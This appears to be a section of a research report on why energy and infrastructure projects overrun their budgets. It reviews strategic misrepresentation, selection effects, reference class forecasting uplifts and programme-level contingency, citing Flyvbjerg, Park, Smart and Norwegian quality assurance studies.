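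Interviews matter because statistics on overruns cannot show whether anyone underestimated costs on purpose. In the 1980s the American planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on urban public transport proposals. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, many told him they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner admitted repeatedly lowering a project's estimated cost and raising its expected passenger numbers for a local politician who wanted it built.

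Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi heard similar accounts in Britain in 2004. One local transport planner told them, "You will often as a planner know the real costs." The planner said it was hard to tell politicians and private partners, who knew that a high cost would reduce the chance of national funding. A project manager said that consultants reject obviously bad projects but have a financial reason to keep doubtful ones going.

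These admissions are strong evidence that misrepresentation happens, since people rarely gain by confessing to it. The Muskrat Falls inquiry documented a case in energy, in which executives held back a higher internal forecast. But interviews cannot show how common the practice is. Wachs called most of his evidence circumstantial, though he also guessed that such abuse was "nearly universal". According to Cantarelli and colleagues, Wachs found that changes of scope, low inflation assumptions and delay accounted for 40% to 90% of the overruns he examined. Promoters can choose a low inflation rate on purpose, so these causes don't rule out deception, but ordinary error could also explain much of the overrun.

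Flyvbjerg goes too far in saying that the American and British interviews falsify the optimism explanation wherever political pressure is high. A planner who deliberately lowers an estimate may also have started with one that was too optimistic. At Muskrat Falls, even the forecast that the executives concealed was much too low.

### How choosing projects creates overruns

Overruns can also occur when every estimator is honest and unbiased. Suppose a government must choose between two projects that will each cost 100. Independent estimators put each project's cost at either 80 or 120, with equal probability, so the estimates are right on average. The government picks the project with the lower estimate.

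| Estimates | Chance | Estimate of the chosen project | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80 | 25% | 80 | 25% |
| One 80, one 120 | 50% | 80 | 25% |
| Both 120 | 25% | 120 | −17% |

The chosen project goes over budget three times out of four, and the average overrun is about 15% (0.75 × 25% − 0.25 × 16.7%). Even a project picked at random would have an average overrun of about 4%, because an error of 20 is a larger percentage of 80 than of 120. Choosing the lower estimate adds the other 10 percentage points or so. With five candidates instead of two, the average overrun would be nearly 24%.

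Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove a general version of this result. Let X be a project's true value and Y its forecast value, with forecasts that are right on average, so that E(Y − X) = 0. If a higher forecast makes approval more likely, then among the approved projects:

E(Y − X | approved) > 0

The approved projects do worse than forecast on average, even if the forecast is only one influence on the decision. A stricter approval threshold widens this gap, because a project then needs a larger forecast error in its favor to be approved.

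Researchers simulated how much projects might overrun because of selection, using 461 road and rail proposals for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the highest apparent ratio of benefits to costs. The selected projects overran by about 15% when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and by about 30% when it was 50%. When the researchers enlarged the pool and selected only a tenth of it, errors with a standard deviation of 40% led to an average overrun of almost 40%. Past studies of transport projects found average overruns between 0% and 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of the usual size.

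Eliasson and Fosgerau say that they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion. They are right, because their simulation uses invented errors and so shows only what could happen. Some studies have found that official benefit-cost ratios have little influence on which projects governments build. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that cost nearly always matters because money is scarce, and that officials drop many expensive-looking ideas before anyone publishes an estimate.

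They also derive a test that uses only completed projects, but they do not run it. If errors simply add to or subtract from a project's true value, forecasts should be most inflated for the projects that turn out worst, because a poor project gets approved only when its forecast makes it look better than it is. If every estimate were equally optimistic and projects were not selected on their forecasts, this pattern would not appear.

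Selection fits the data on solar farms well. Its effect is small when estimates are accurate, and solar builders buy standard equipment at known prices. It fits the data on reactors less well. In the 2014 data, about 97% of reactors went over budget, and the median overrun of 65% means the typical estimate was about 40% below the actual cost. For honest errors to produce this, owners would have needed a large pool of reactor proposals with widely varying errors, and would have had to choose mainly the cheapest-looking ones. France had much less choice of this kind because it built its fleet as a planned series under one utility.

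The two sides also disagree about whether the wrong projects get built. Flyvbjerg argues that they do, because the projects that look best on paper are the ones with the most misleading figures. He calls this "survival of the un-fittest". Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that approved projects are still better on average than a random selection, so long as better projects tend to have better forecasts. That condition can fail when promoters lie. Suppose a government must choose between two power lines that would each bring benefits of 120. The first would cost 100, and its promoter says so. The second would cost 130, but its promoter says 90. If the government trusts both figures, it picks the second and loses 10 instead of gaining 20.

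The four causes can also reinforce one another. An unfinished design makes estimates less certain, which strengthens the selection effect. The missing details also let optimistic or dishonest planners choose convenient assumptions. If a dishonest planner wins, rivals may have to make similar assumptions to compete.

### Deadlines and shortened preparation

If immature design is a large part of why estimates come out too low, anything that makes developers start sooner should make the underestimates worse. Many subsidies unintentionally encourage developers to do so. For example, a government may offer a tax credit only to projects that begin construction before a certain date, to avoid an open-ended commitment.

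Suppose a plant would cost $1 billion after proper preparation, but the developer would then miss the deadline for a 30% tax credit. Starting early would lead to rework that adds 10% to the cost. The developer would spend $1.1 billion, get $330 million back and pay $770 million, which is $230 million less than if it had waited. Starting early therefore makes sense for the developer even if it forecasts the rework honestly, although society wastes $100 million of labour and materials.

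Greig and colleagues interviewed 20 senior energy executives about this problem for 45 to 60 minutes each, all with at least 15 years of experience. Most said that preparing a project usually takes about as long as building it. Thirteen said that most companies cut their preparation short when generous, time-limited incentives are available, and the other seven said that somewhat more companies do so than without such incentives.

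The executives also expected the incentives to increase the amount of building, and much of the extra building to go badly.

| Expected effect of generous incentives | Increase | No change | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and value of completed projects | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Completed projects that meet their targets | 3 | 15 | 2 |
| Completed projects that miss their targets | 20 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, three executives expected a large increase and 17 expected some increase. Together, the answers imply that most of the additional projects would miss their budgets, schedules or expected benefits. The incentives may still be justified, since a wind farm that finishes late and 10% over budget can still be worth having.

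The executives also worried about new companies. All 20 said that incentives attract more firms to the sector, but none expected them to attract more experienced and competent ones. Seventeen thought newcomers prepare less rigorously than established firms.

These are the opinions of a narrow group. Greig, who worked in project development for 25 years, chose the executives from his own network. Eight of the 19 executives thanked by name in the paper work for GHD or Worley, engineering firms that sell this kind of preparatory work. They may well be right that preparation matters, but they have a commercial reason to say so. One participant who works in wind, solar and batteries blamed recent cost increases more on the ordinary difficulties of construction than on enthusiasm for green projects. The study did not compare the overruns of rushed and unrushed projects, which would be a much better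 test.

Greig and colleagues expect mature technologies to have the least trouble with low estimates, because developers of wind and solar farms usually need bank loans. Banks have little to gain from an optimistic forecast and much to lose, so they tend to reject badly prepared projects before construction. They seldom lend to hydrogen, carbon removal or advanced nuclear projects, whose developers must rely on their own money, venture capital and governments. The projects most like the pioneer plants RAND studied therefore face the weakest outside check on their estimates.

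### Hirschman's hiding hand

Some scholars have argued that underestimating costs can be useful. One version of the argument is that deliberately low official estimates keep contractors from wasting public money. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reject it because a false estimate can lead a government to build the wrong project, as with the two power lines.

The economist Albert Hirschman had made a subtler argument in 1967, after studying eleven projects financed by the World Bank. He thought that planners sincerely underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve them. So, in his view, they start projects they would never have started had they foreseen every difficulty, and once committed they find solutions. Hirschman called this the "hiding hand". His main example was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, built to use the bamboo growing nearby. The bamboo flowered and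 died soon after the mill opened, so the managers had to find other supplies, and the mill ended up with more varied sources of material than its planners had intended.

Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested Hirschman's idea in 2016 on 2,062 projects. If he was right, benefits should usually exceed their forecasts by more than costs do. They found this in only about one project in five. On average, costs were higher than forecast and benefits were lower, so optimism had led forecasters to overestimate the benefits as well as underestimate the difficulties.

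Critics such as Lavagnon Ika and Philipp Lepenies replied that the test was based on a misreading of Hirschman. They argued that he was interested in how people respond to unexpected trouble, and that the value of what they create may not appear among the benefits that planners forecast. This is a reasonable objection to the measurements, but it does not show that the hiding hand holds as a general rule. Eleven projects cannot establish how often ingenuity overcomes such trouble, and a benefit that nobody defines in advance is very hard to test.

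Power plants seem unlikely to benefit from this kind of luck. A dam's river and turbines limit how much electricity it can generate, so an unexpected benefit large enough to offset a doubled cost would have to come from outside the project, perhaps from lessons that make later plants cheaper.

German solar power may be the closest thing in energy to a case where a low estimate did some good. Parliament might have refused to continue supporting it in 2004 if it had expected the surcharge to reach about €20 a month per household, and the spending helped make panels cheaper around the world. But the households that paid never got to decide whether cheaper panels were worth the money to them. The owners of the V.C. Summer reactors also began without knowing how hard the work would be, and they abandoned both units.

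## Whether correction methods make budgets more accurate

A government can correct low estimates without knowing why they are low. If similar projects typically cost 40% more than their estimates, it can add 40% to the next estimate, whether the overruns came from poor ground conditions, optimism or deception. This is the idea behind reference class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg developed for infrastructure from Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy.

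### Reference class forecasting in three steps

The forecaster first chooses a reference class, which is a group of completed projects that resemble the planned one. The forecaster then calculates each project's cost overrun and ranks the results, which shows how often past estimates were too low and by how much. Whoever is paying decides how much risk of an overrun to accept, and the forecaster adds the matching percentage, called an uplift, to the estimate. For a 20% risk, the uplift is the overrun that a fifth of the past projects exceeded.

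In *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*, Budzier, Flyvbjerg and two colleagues at Oxford Global Projects applied these steps to Switzerland's planned underground stores for radioactive waste. Swiss reactor owners pay for the stores in advance, through state-controlled funds whose size depends on the cost estimate. The final cost will be known only decades after the last reactor closes. By then the owners will probably no longer exist in their present form, so the public will have to cover any shortfall.

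The reference class contains 216 nuclear projects. The table applies its uplifts to a base estimate of 10 billion.

| Accepted risk of overrun | Budget | Uplift | Total, billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | P20 | 15% | 11.5 |
| 50% | P50 | 67% | 16.7 |
| 20% | P80 | 202% | 30.2 |
| 10% | P90 | 281% | 38.1 |
| 5% | P95 | 427% | 52.7 |

The real base estimate of about CHF 8.1 billion becomes CHF 13.6 billion at P50 and CHF 24.5 billion at P80. The reactor owners had planned a contingency of 23%, which would have been enough for only 28% of the past projects.

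Even the 28% assumes that the past budgets contained no contingency, which the researchers could not check. If they all included 10%, the comparable starting point would be 11 billion instead of 10 billion. The Swiss budget of 12.3 billion is only 12% above 11 billion, a margin that would have been enough for about 17% of past projects.

Uplifts also have to be measured from the same stage as the estimate they correct. In their report on dams, Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn that uplifts measured from a late estimate are too small for an earlier one. The Swiss forecast seems to have this problem. Its uplifts are measured from the decision to build, but its estimate dates from 2016, and Switzerland does not expect to make that decision until 2031. In this respect, the uplifts are probably too low.

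### How the choice of class changes the answer

Of the 216 projects in the Swiss reference class, 194 are reactors and only 22 are waste facilities. The researchers also considered underground mines, which seem at least as similar to a deep waste store as reactors are.

| Possible reference class | Projects | Median overrun | P50 budget on a base of 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep mines (below 300 m) | 20 | 0% | 10.0 billion |
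| Other underground mines (below 100 m) | 11 | 33% | 13.3 billion |
| High-level waste facilities | 11 | 40% | 14.0 billion |
| Reactors | 194 | 68% | 16.8 billion |
| Low- and intermediate-level waste facilities | 11 | 73% | 17.3 billion |

The researchers combined the three nuclear groups because they found no statistically significant difference between their overruns. They left out the mines because the combined nuclear group had significantly larger overruns. These tests give limited support for the grouping, because a test can easily miss a large difference when a group has only 11 projects. Neither kind of waste facility differed significantly from the shallower mines either (p = 0.34 and p = 0.13). The combined group that did differ from the mines was 90% reactors.

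The waste facilities had significantly larger overruns than the deep mines, so a nuclear reference class is still defensible. But the 202% uplift mostly reflects reactor overruns. The worst fifth of the 22 waste facilities is only four or five projects, too few to estimate how often a waste store's cost triples.

A narrow reference class resembles the planned project more closely but contains fewer cases, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest using at least 20 to 30. Even among reactors, the median overrun ranges from 47% for pressurised water designs to 119% for boiling water designs, according to Oxford Global Projects. A sponsor who can choose the class therefore has considerable influence over the budget.

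### The Niagara Tunnel's risk allowance

Owners more often set contingency by simulating a list of the project's own risks. For the Niagara Tunnel, Ontario Power Generation allowed C$96 million and 36 weeks for 90% certainty on the tunnelling contract. The approved budget of C$985.2 million included C$112 million of contingency for the whole project, or 13% of the base estimate.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier report a final cost of C$1.5 billion and call this a 62% increase, but C$1.5 billion is 52% above the budget. The 62% matches a revised 2009 estimate of C$1.6 billion, so they probably compared the budget with that estimate by mistake. Even at C$1.5 billion, the project cost about C$630 million more than its base estimate, which is between five and six times the contingency.

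One project in ten should exceed a 90% allowance, so a single overrun does not prove the allowance was wrong. The size of the overrun is stronger evidence. At the planned average of 14.55 metres a day, boring 10.2 km would have taken about 700 days. At the actual 6.06 metres a day, it took nearly 1,700. The difference accounts for about 32 months of the 42-month delay. The risk analysis must have treated such slow boring as very unlikely or left it out.

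Risk lists also go wrong when one problem causes several others. Suppose a project with a base cost of 100 has ten risks, each with a 20% chance of adding 10. If they are independent, a budget of 140 has about a 97% chance of being enough. If bad ground causes all ten, so that they occur together or not at all, the average cost is 120 as before, but there is a 20% chance that the project costs 200. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence would report about a 97% chance that 140 is enough, when the actual chance is 80%.

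A reference class avoids both problems because past overruns already include the surprises and the chain reactions. It would have given Niagara a much larger allowance, though again the size depends on the class. The dam uplifts of 34% and 104% turn C$985 million into about C$1.3 billion at P50 and C$2.0 billion at P80. A class of 117 bridges and tunnels, whose overruns Oxford Global Projects measured against estimates without contingency, gives about C$1.05 billion and C$1.4 billion. The tunnel would have exceeded the last figure too, but by much less than it exceeded its real budget. (The uplifts exclude inflation and the tunnel's costs do not, so this is only a rough comparison.)

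### British uplifts since 2003

Britain has used uplifts for longer than any other country. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives an upper and a lower uplift for each type of project, based on the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 review of 50 large public projects.

| Project type | Upper uplift on capital cost | Lower uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% |
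| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 10% |

The upper figure is the average overrun of past projects, measured from the outline business case, a stage before final approval. Planners start with this figure as the uplift and reduce it as they deal with the causes of past overruns. In the guidance's example, a specialist hospital with a base cost of £100 million starts with an uplift of 51%. The planners hire an experienced contractor, reuse a proven design and improve the business case, which reduces the uplift to 39%. They should aim to reduce it to 4% by the time they award the contract.

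These reductions bring back the judgement that the method was meant to avoid, because planners have to decide how completely they have dealt with each risk. HM Treasury asks for independent checks of the evidence, but later data suggest that 4% is too low even for a well-prepared project. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which Oxford Global Projects wrote for the transport department, found a median overrun of 13% for 149 buildings, measured from the full business case. Extreme overruns became rarer as planning advanced, but the rest of the distribution changed much less. The department's guidance, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, now tells planners to keep some uplift even when they have identified the risks well.

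The same update shows how much an uplift can change with better data. In 2005 Flyvbjerg gave a P50 uplift of 40% for British railways, based on 46 projects. The 2020 update uses 355 railways, with a median overrun of 19%. This reduces the P50 uplift on a £4 billion line from £1.6 billion to about £0.8 billion.

### Did British budgets become more accurate?

The most direct evidence comes from *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021), which covers 39 large British transport projects that the government approved after uplifts became compulsory in 2003 and completed before 2019. Their average overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in the Mott MacDonald review. The transport department budgets at P50, so about half of the projects should have stayed within budget, and 62% did.

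Much of the fall from 38% to 5% probably has other causes. The earlier sample included buildings, equipment and other public projects, whereas 35 of the 39 later projects were roads, which tend to have small overruns. HM Treasury's description of the earlier data implies that those overruns were measured from the outline business case, but Park measured from the later approval of construction. By then, planners have discovered many of the extra costs.

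A larger budget also reduces the measured overrun without changing what the project costs. If a project estimated at 100 costs 138, the overrun is 38%. Adding 31% to the budget in advance reduces the overrun to 5%. The method is supposed to do this, and a treasury benefits from knowing the likely bill sooner.

Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones whose planners had used simulations instead of reference classes. The American budgets should have had a 70% chance of being enough, but only 53% of the projects stayed within them. This is reasonable evidence that the British budgets' stated probabilities were more accurate. The comparison of average overruns is less convincing. The British projects averaged 5.3% and the American ones 7.7%, but the gap became statistically significant only after Park raised the British budgets to a hypothetical P70 level. For roads alone,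 the adjusted difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.085).

The American projects are a comparison group, but projects were not randomly assigned to one method or the other, and the two countries differ in many other ways. Park also left out cancelled projects.

Individual British projects remained very hard to predict. Their costs ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, compared with 27 in the United States. An uplift can correct a group's average error, but it cannot predict which project will cost nearly three times its budget.

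### Norway's external quality assurance

Norway relies more on independent review. Since 2000 its finance ministry has required outside consultants to examine the estimates for large state projects before parliament approves funding. The consultants produce their own probability curve for the cost. Parliament normally approves a budget near P85, but the agency in charge gets a target near P50 and needs approval from a higher authority to spend the difference.

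Norwegian researchers who studied the early projects found that roughly four-fifths stayed within the approved budget, close to the intended 85%. It is hard to know how much of this good record is due to the reviews, because every large project goes through one and there is no unreviewed group for comparison. Norway also had smaller overruns than most countries to begin with, since Odeck's earlier study of its roads had found an average of only 7.9%.

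The consultants work largely from each project's own risks, so the results are stronger evidence for independent checking than for reference classes. The results also provide little evidence about earlier estimates, which for Norwegian roads grew by 30% to 50% during early planning.

### Tests against other forecasting methods

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 studies and finds the results generally favourable but mixed. These are some of the tests it describes.

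| Projects | Number | Result for reference class forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish public buildings | 420 | Most accurate before design; other statistical methods did better afterwards |
| Construction projects | 23 | More accurate than simulation and a standard method of tracking costs |
| Icelandic transport | 110 | No clear need for it, as existing estimates were fairly accurate |
| Decommissioning of US reactors | 9 | Mixed; did better when planners wanted a high chance of staying within budget |
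| Danish public megaproject | 1 | No improvement |
| World Bank hydropower | 57 | Stopped some bad projects but also some good ones |

The Turkish result makes sense. Before design, an estimator knows little about the building, so the record of other buildings is the best guide. The drawings later provide information that a general uplift does not reflect.

Most tests of correction methods apply them to completed projects. Park points out that these tests cannot show how well the methods work in real decisions, because nobody involved in those projects knew an uplift would be applied. Sponsors who expect an uplift may change their estimates.

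In their hydropower study, Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan examined whether the method leads to better decisions. They found that uplifts would have prevented some losses but would not have improved the economic performance of the 57 projects overall.

Accurate uplifts can stop good projects. Suppose a government is considering many dams, each with a base estimate of 1 billion and benefits of 1.5 billion. More than half of the dams in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data overran by less than 50%, so most of the planned dams would be worth building. But the mean overrun was 96%, so the average dam would cost 1.96 billion and the programme would lose money. If the government added a 96% uplift to each estimate, it would reject every dam. That is better than building all of them, but it means that the dams worth building are not built either.

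Only information about the individual sites could distinguish the two, which is a strong reason to combine a reference class with a project's own risk analysis. Several researchers have done this, for example by starting from the reference class and updating it with evidence about the project. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues consider these combinations promising but note that most of the tests are small or use simulated data.

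### Whether a larger budget just gets spent

Some officials worry that contractors will spend any contingency they know about. Flyvbjerg and Budzier call this the "red-meat syndrome" and propose dividing the money among three levels. The contract manager controls contingency up to P30, the project manager up to P50 and the funder up to P80. With the Swiss uplifts and a base of 10 billion, the contract manager would have a budget of 12.6 billion and the project manager 16.7 billion, while the funder would hold another 13.5 billion in reserve. At Heathrow's Terminal 5, contractors received a share of the unspent contingency as a bonus, which gave them a reason not to spend it.

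Park's data are evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that builders always use up their budgets, because the median British project came in about 5% under. The data cannot show whether those projects would have cost less with smaller budgets. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues want researchers to follow projects after the uplift to find out.

They also doubt that funders will accept the full uplift. A finance minister may agree to add only 20% when past overruns justify 68%. That could be worse than adding either nothing or the full 68%, since it gives planners room to add features but would not cover a typical large overrun.

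### Sponsors who expect the uplift

A sponsor who knows about the uplift can cancel it out by submitting a lower base estimate. Suppose a sponsor believes a plant needs a base estimate of 1 billion, the uplift will be 40%, and the government will reject anything above 1 billion. The sponsor submits a base estimate of 714 million. The government adds 40%, gets 1 billion and approves the plant, believing it has corrected for bias.

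The method's two best-known advocates disagreed about how serious this problem is. According to Park, Flyvbjerg thought reference class forecasting had little potential where political pressure was the main cause of low estimates, while Kahneman thought it would still help if an independent body checked the estimates. Park takes the British results as support for Kahneman, but they do not show who was right, because the study did not measure how much political pressure each project faced.

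If many sponsors manipulate their base estimates, their overruns will eventually enter the reference class and raise the next uplift. For dams and reactors this would take a decade or more, and sponsors could then lower their estimates again. Comparing unit costs as well is a quicker defence. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest this for catching inflated estimates, but it could also expose ones that are too low. A base estimate of 714 million would stand out if every similar plant had cost at least 1 billion per gigawatt. The comparison works best for familiar designs and offers less protection for novel ones, whose estimates are the least certain.

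### Old projects and interested advisers

A reference class reflects only past projects. Chapman found that Swedish roads typically overran by just 2.7%, so applying the international median of 16% would give Swedish planners about 13% more than they need. For power lines, an uplift could be too small. Average overruns in the databases are 8% or less, but the cost of an unchanged German grid rose by 23% to 30% in real terms within a few years. An uplift based on those averages would have covered only a small part of the increase.

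Flyvbjerg and Budzier reply that dam overruns have not shrunk in 60 years, so old dams are still a fair guide to new ones. They also tell forecasters to keep adding recent projects. This answer is good for dams but weaker for technologies whose markets change quickly, because forecasters can only build a large reference class for them by including outdated projects.

Critics such as Love and Pinto also reject the claim that the method accounts for "unknown unknowns". A reference class includes the surprises that hit earlier projects, which a risk list usually misses, but it gives no probability for a kind of shock that none of those projects experienced.

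Many of the people who recommend reference class forecasting also sell it. Flyvbjerg and Budzier are directors of the consultancy Oxford Global Projects. It prepared the Swiss forecast and wrote the 2020 British update, which includes a review describing the method as best practice. The foundation that commissioned the Swiss forecast, the Schweizerische Energie-Stiftung, had already called for a 100% surcharge on the official estimate. In slides for Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, the consultancy says Kahneman called its forecasting tool "the single most important piece of advice" on improving forecasts, but in the Swiss study the same quotation refers to the general practice of using data from similar projects.

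None of this makes the uplifts wrong, and researchers with no connection to the firm have also found that the method improves estimates. Critics have positions to defend too. Pinto, for example, co-wrote the 2025 review, which cites his objections to the method. The commercial interest matters most where outsiders cannot check the work. Anyone can question the Swiss forecast's choice of reactors over mines, because the report lists its projects and publishes its tests. But it does not publish each project's estimated and actual costs, so nobody outside the firm can recalculate the 202%.

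## What the evidence implies for budgeting decarbonisation

An uplift corrects the estimate for one project, but a government decarbonising its electricity supply pays for dozens of projects at once. Whether it stays within its total budget depends mostly on the mix of technologies and on whether the projects tend to go over budget together.

### Two programmes with the same budget

Suppose a government budgets 100 billion for power plants and power lines, and can spend 40 billion of that on either reactors or more wind and solar farms. The table applies Sovacool and Ryu's mean overruns, as pv magazine reports them, to both programmes.

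| | Mean overrun | Nuclear programme: budget | Expected overspend | Renewable programme: budget | Expected overspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 102.5% | 40 | 41.0 | 0 | – |
| Wind | 5.2% | 30 | 1.6 | 50 | 2.6 |
| Solar | −2.2% | 10 | −0.2 | 30 | −0.7 |
| Transmission | −3.6% | 20 | −0.7 | 20 | −0.7 |
| Total | – | 100 | 41.6 | 100 | 1.2 |

The nuclear programme should cost about 42% more than its budget and the renewable programme about 1% more, so a single uplift for all energy projects would be a mistake. The overall mean of 40.6% would nearly cover the nuclear programme's expected overrun, but it would give the renewable programme about 39 billion that it probably would not need.

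The calculation shows which budget is more likely to hold. It does not show which programme is cheaper, because 100 billion buys a different amount of electricity in each case. The programmes also provide different services, since reactors can run on still winter nights.

Past average overruns may not hold either. If power lines cost 25% more than planned, roughly as the unchanged German network did, and wind farms cost 19% more, as Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind did, the renewable programme would overrun by 14%. If reactors overran by 47%, the median for pressurised water designs, the nuclear programme would overrun by 19%. The gap between the programmes could plausibly be much smaller than 40 percentage points.

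### When many projects reduce risk

A programme of many projects can be more predictable than any one of them, because some overruns coincide with underruns elsewhere. How much this helps depends on the correlation between projects. This is 0 if one project's overrun tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if all the overruns rise and fall together. Smart (2012), in *Here, There Be Dragons*, gives the formula for the spread of two combined costs. For n projects of equal size, it becomes:

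Programme standard deviation = s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

Here s is the standard deviation of one project's overrun, and r is the correlation between the overruns of any two projects. The table uses an assumed s of 60 percentage points.

| Correlation | 20 projects | 100 projects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 points | 6 points |
| 0.1 | 23 points | 20 points |
| 0.3 | 35 points | 33 points |
| 1 | 60 points | 60 points |

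At a correlation of 0.3, going from 20 projects to 100 hardly reduces the standard deviation, which never falls below about 33 points however many projects the government adds. Adding projects does not change the expected overrun either. A hundred reactors with a mean overrun of 102.5% would still cost about twice their combined budget.

Nobody knows the right correlation to assume between project costs in a decarbonisation programme. The National Research Council's *The Owner's Role in Project Risk Management* (2005) points out that investors can estimate correlations from share prices, but owners of one-of-a-kind projects have no comparable data. It gives two reasons to expect some correlation: higher steel prices raise the cost of every project that uses steel, and a design flaw can affect every plant that shares the design. A third reason is that interest rates affect wind farms, power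 lines and reactors alike.

Correlations can also rise when they matter most. *The Portfolio Effect And The Free Lunch* (Smart, 2009) compares this to a stock market crash, in which shares that normally move separately fall together. A planner who estimated correlations from quiet years would have been badly prepared for the shortages and higher interest rates after 2021.

### How much contingency a programme needs

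Under US Department of Energy guidance, planners usually calculate contingency for each project as the gap between the expected or P50 cost and the P80 cost. Koellner and Peeples (2024) prove in *Triage the Sub-Projects* that adding up these contingencies gives a programme too much if project costs are independent and normally distributed. This is because the standard deviation of the total cost is then the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations, which is always less than the sum of the standard deviations.

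Suppose each of the 20 projects has an expected cost of 5 billion and a standard deviation of 3 billion. If costs follow a bell curve, P80 is 0.84 standard deviations above the expected cost, so the separate contingencies add up to about 50 billion. A shared contingency of about 11 billion gives an 80% chance of covering the whole programme if the project costs are independent, but about 29 billion is needed if the correlation between them is 0.3.

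Joubert and Pretorius (2017), in *Using risk simulation to reduce the capital cost requirement*, found a smaller saving when they simulated the risks of 86 port and rail projects together. The programme needed a contingency about 8 percentage points lower than the separate contingencies combined. They used the projects' own risk lists rather than final costs, so the simulation left out any risks that weren't on the lists.

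Smart used the actual outcomes of 112 NASA space missions, whose costs had grown by an average of 53% and a median of 32%. He calculated how much funding each of ten projects would need for the programme to have an 80% chance of staying within its total budget. His figures imply the following totals for an expected cost of 100.

| Assumption | Funding for each project | Total | Total with every project at P80 |
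|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves, independent | 61st percentile | 108 | 125 |
| Spread of past missions, independent | 74.7th percentile | 123 | 143 |
| Spread of past missions, correlation of 0.2 | 77th percentile | 131 | 143 |

Even in the last row, combining projects cuts contingency from 43 to 31, a saving of more than a quarter, but a planner who assumed independent bell curves would set aside only 8. Smart overstates his result when he calls the benefit of combining projects a myth on the grounds that the 77th percentile is so close to the 80th.

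The danger is greater when each project's budget is below its expected cost. In one of Smart's examples, a project has a budget of 100 and a 25% chance of costing 120. Its budget is enough three times out of four, but two such independent projects have only a 56% chance of staying within their combined budget, and 20 have a 0.3% chance. Each project's expected cost is 105, so the programme needs a reserve of 5 per project to cover the average outcome.

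Smart compares cost distributions that all have a P70 of $600 to show how much they can still differ at higher percentiles. At P95, the cost is $814 on a bell curve and $1,401 on a skewed lognormal curve. He suggests that planners also report the average cost when costs exceed the budget. A treasury funding a programme of several dams or reactors should want that figure at least as much as the P80.

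### Who should hold the reserve

Savings on one project can pay for overruns on another only if someone returns the money. Suppose two projects each have a budget of 100, and one needs 80 while the other needs 120. If the managers of the cheaper project spend the spare 20 on better offices and equipment, the two projects cost 220 instead of 200. The National Research Council suspects that this is common but hard to detect, because the money appears in the accounts as an ordinary cost. It recommends a central reserve, controlled by people who are not promoting any of the projects.

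*Optimism Bias and Contingency at Homes England* (Bartlett, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way to size the reserve when two forecasts differ. If a project's own risk analysis supports a contingency of 150 million and a reference class supports 400 million, the project could hold 150 million and the programme the other 250 million. Adding up these differences across many projects would repeat the mistake that Koellner and Peeples describe, so the total is better treated as an upper limit.

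A central reserve ties up money that could fund other projects, and a crew may stand idle while officials decide whether to release it. IRM's *Managing Cost Risk & Uncertainty In Infrastructure Projects* therefore recommends making release decisions quickly and with good information, citing the London Olympics.

Norway's split between a P50 target for the agency and a budget near P85 has worked fairly well. Klakegg (2025), in *State of Norwegian Projects*, reports that 94 projects finished on average 4.4% above target but 4.8% below budget, which implies a reserve of only about 10% between the two. Even with that small reserve, 74% of the projects stayed within budget, though this was short of the intended 85%. A 10% reserve would do little to cover overruns on a programme of reactors.

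### What each planning choice costs

A government can also try to make the projects themselves more predictable, or make somebody else pay for overruns.

| Choice | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Central contingency | Savings on some projects cover overruns on others | Idle money and slower decisions |
| Staged approval | The government can stop before spending much | Reviews, and preparation of projects that it then drops |
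| Finishing design first | Fewer omissions and less rework | A later start |
| Repeated designs | Later units reuse drawings and skills | One flaw can affect every unit |
| Smaller units | Less money depends on any one project | Lost economies of scale, more sites and grid connections |
| Auctions that shift risk | Developers pay for overruns | Higher bids and cancelled projects |

Staged approval is worth paying for when early work reveals a lot about the final cost. Suppose a plant would bring benefits of 1.2 billion and is equally likely to cost 1.0 or 1.5 billion. A government that commits immediately loses 50 million on average. If it first spends 70 million of the budget on preparation that reveals the true cost, and cancels the plant if that cost is 1.5 billion, it gains 65 million on average. Immediate commitment would be better only if delay cost more than 115 million.

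The reviews need not take long. Norway's second outside review, which comes before parliament approves the money, normally takes two to five months, according to NTNU's *The quality assurance scheme*. Costs still grew during early planning. According to *Norwegian state project model*, the government introduced a P50 target at the first review in 2017, required a log of changes, and made ministries bring large increases back to the Cabinet. State-owned companies responsible for their own investments are exempt, so the equivalent of Snowy Hydro or EDF would probably be subject to neither review.

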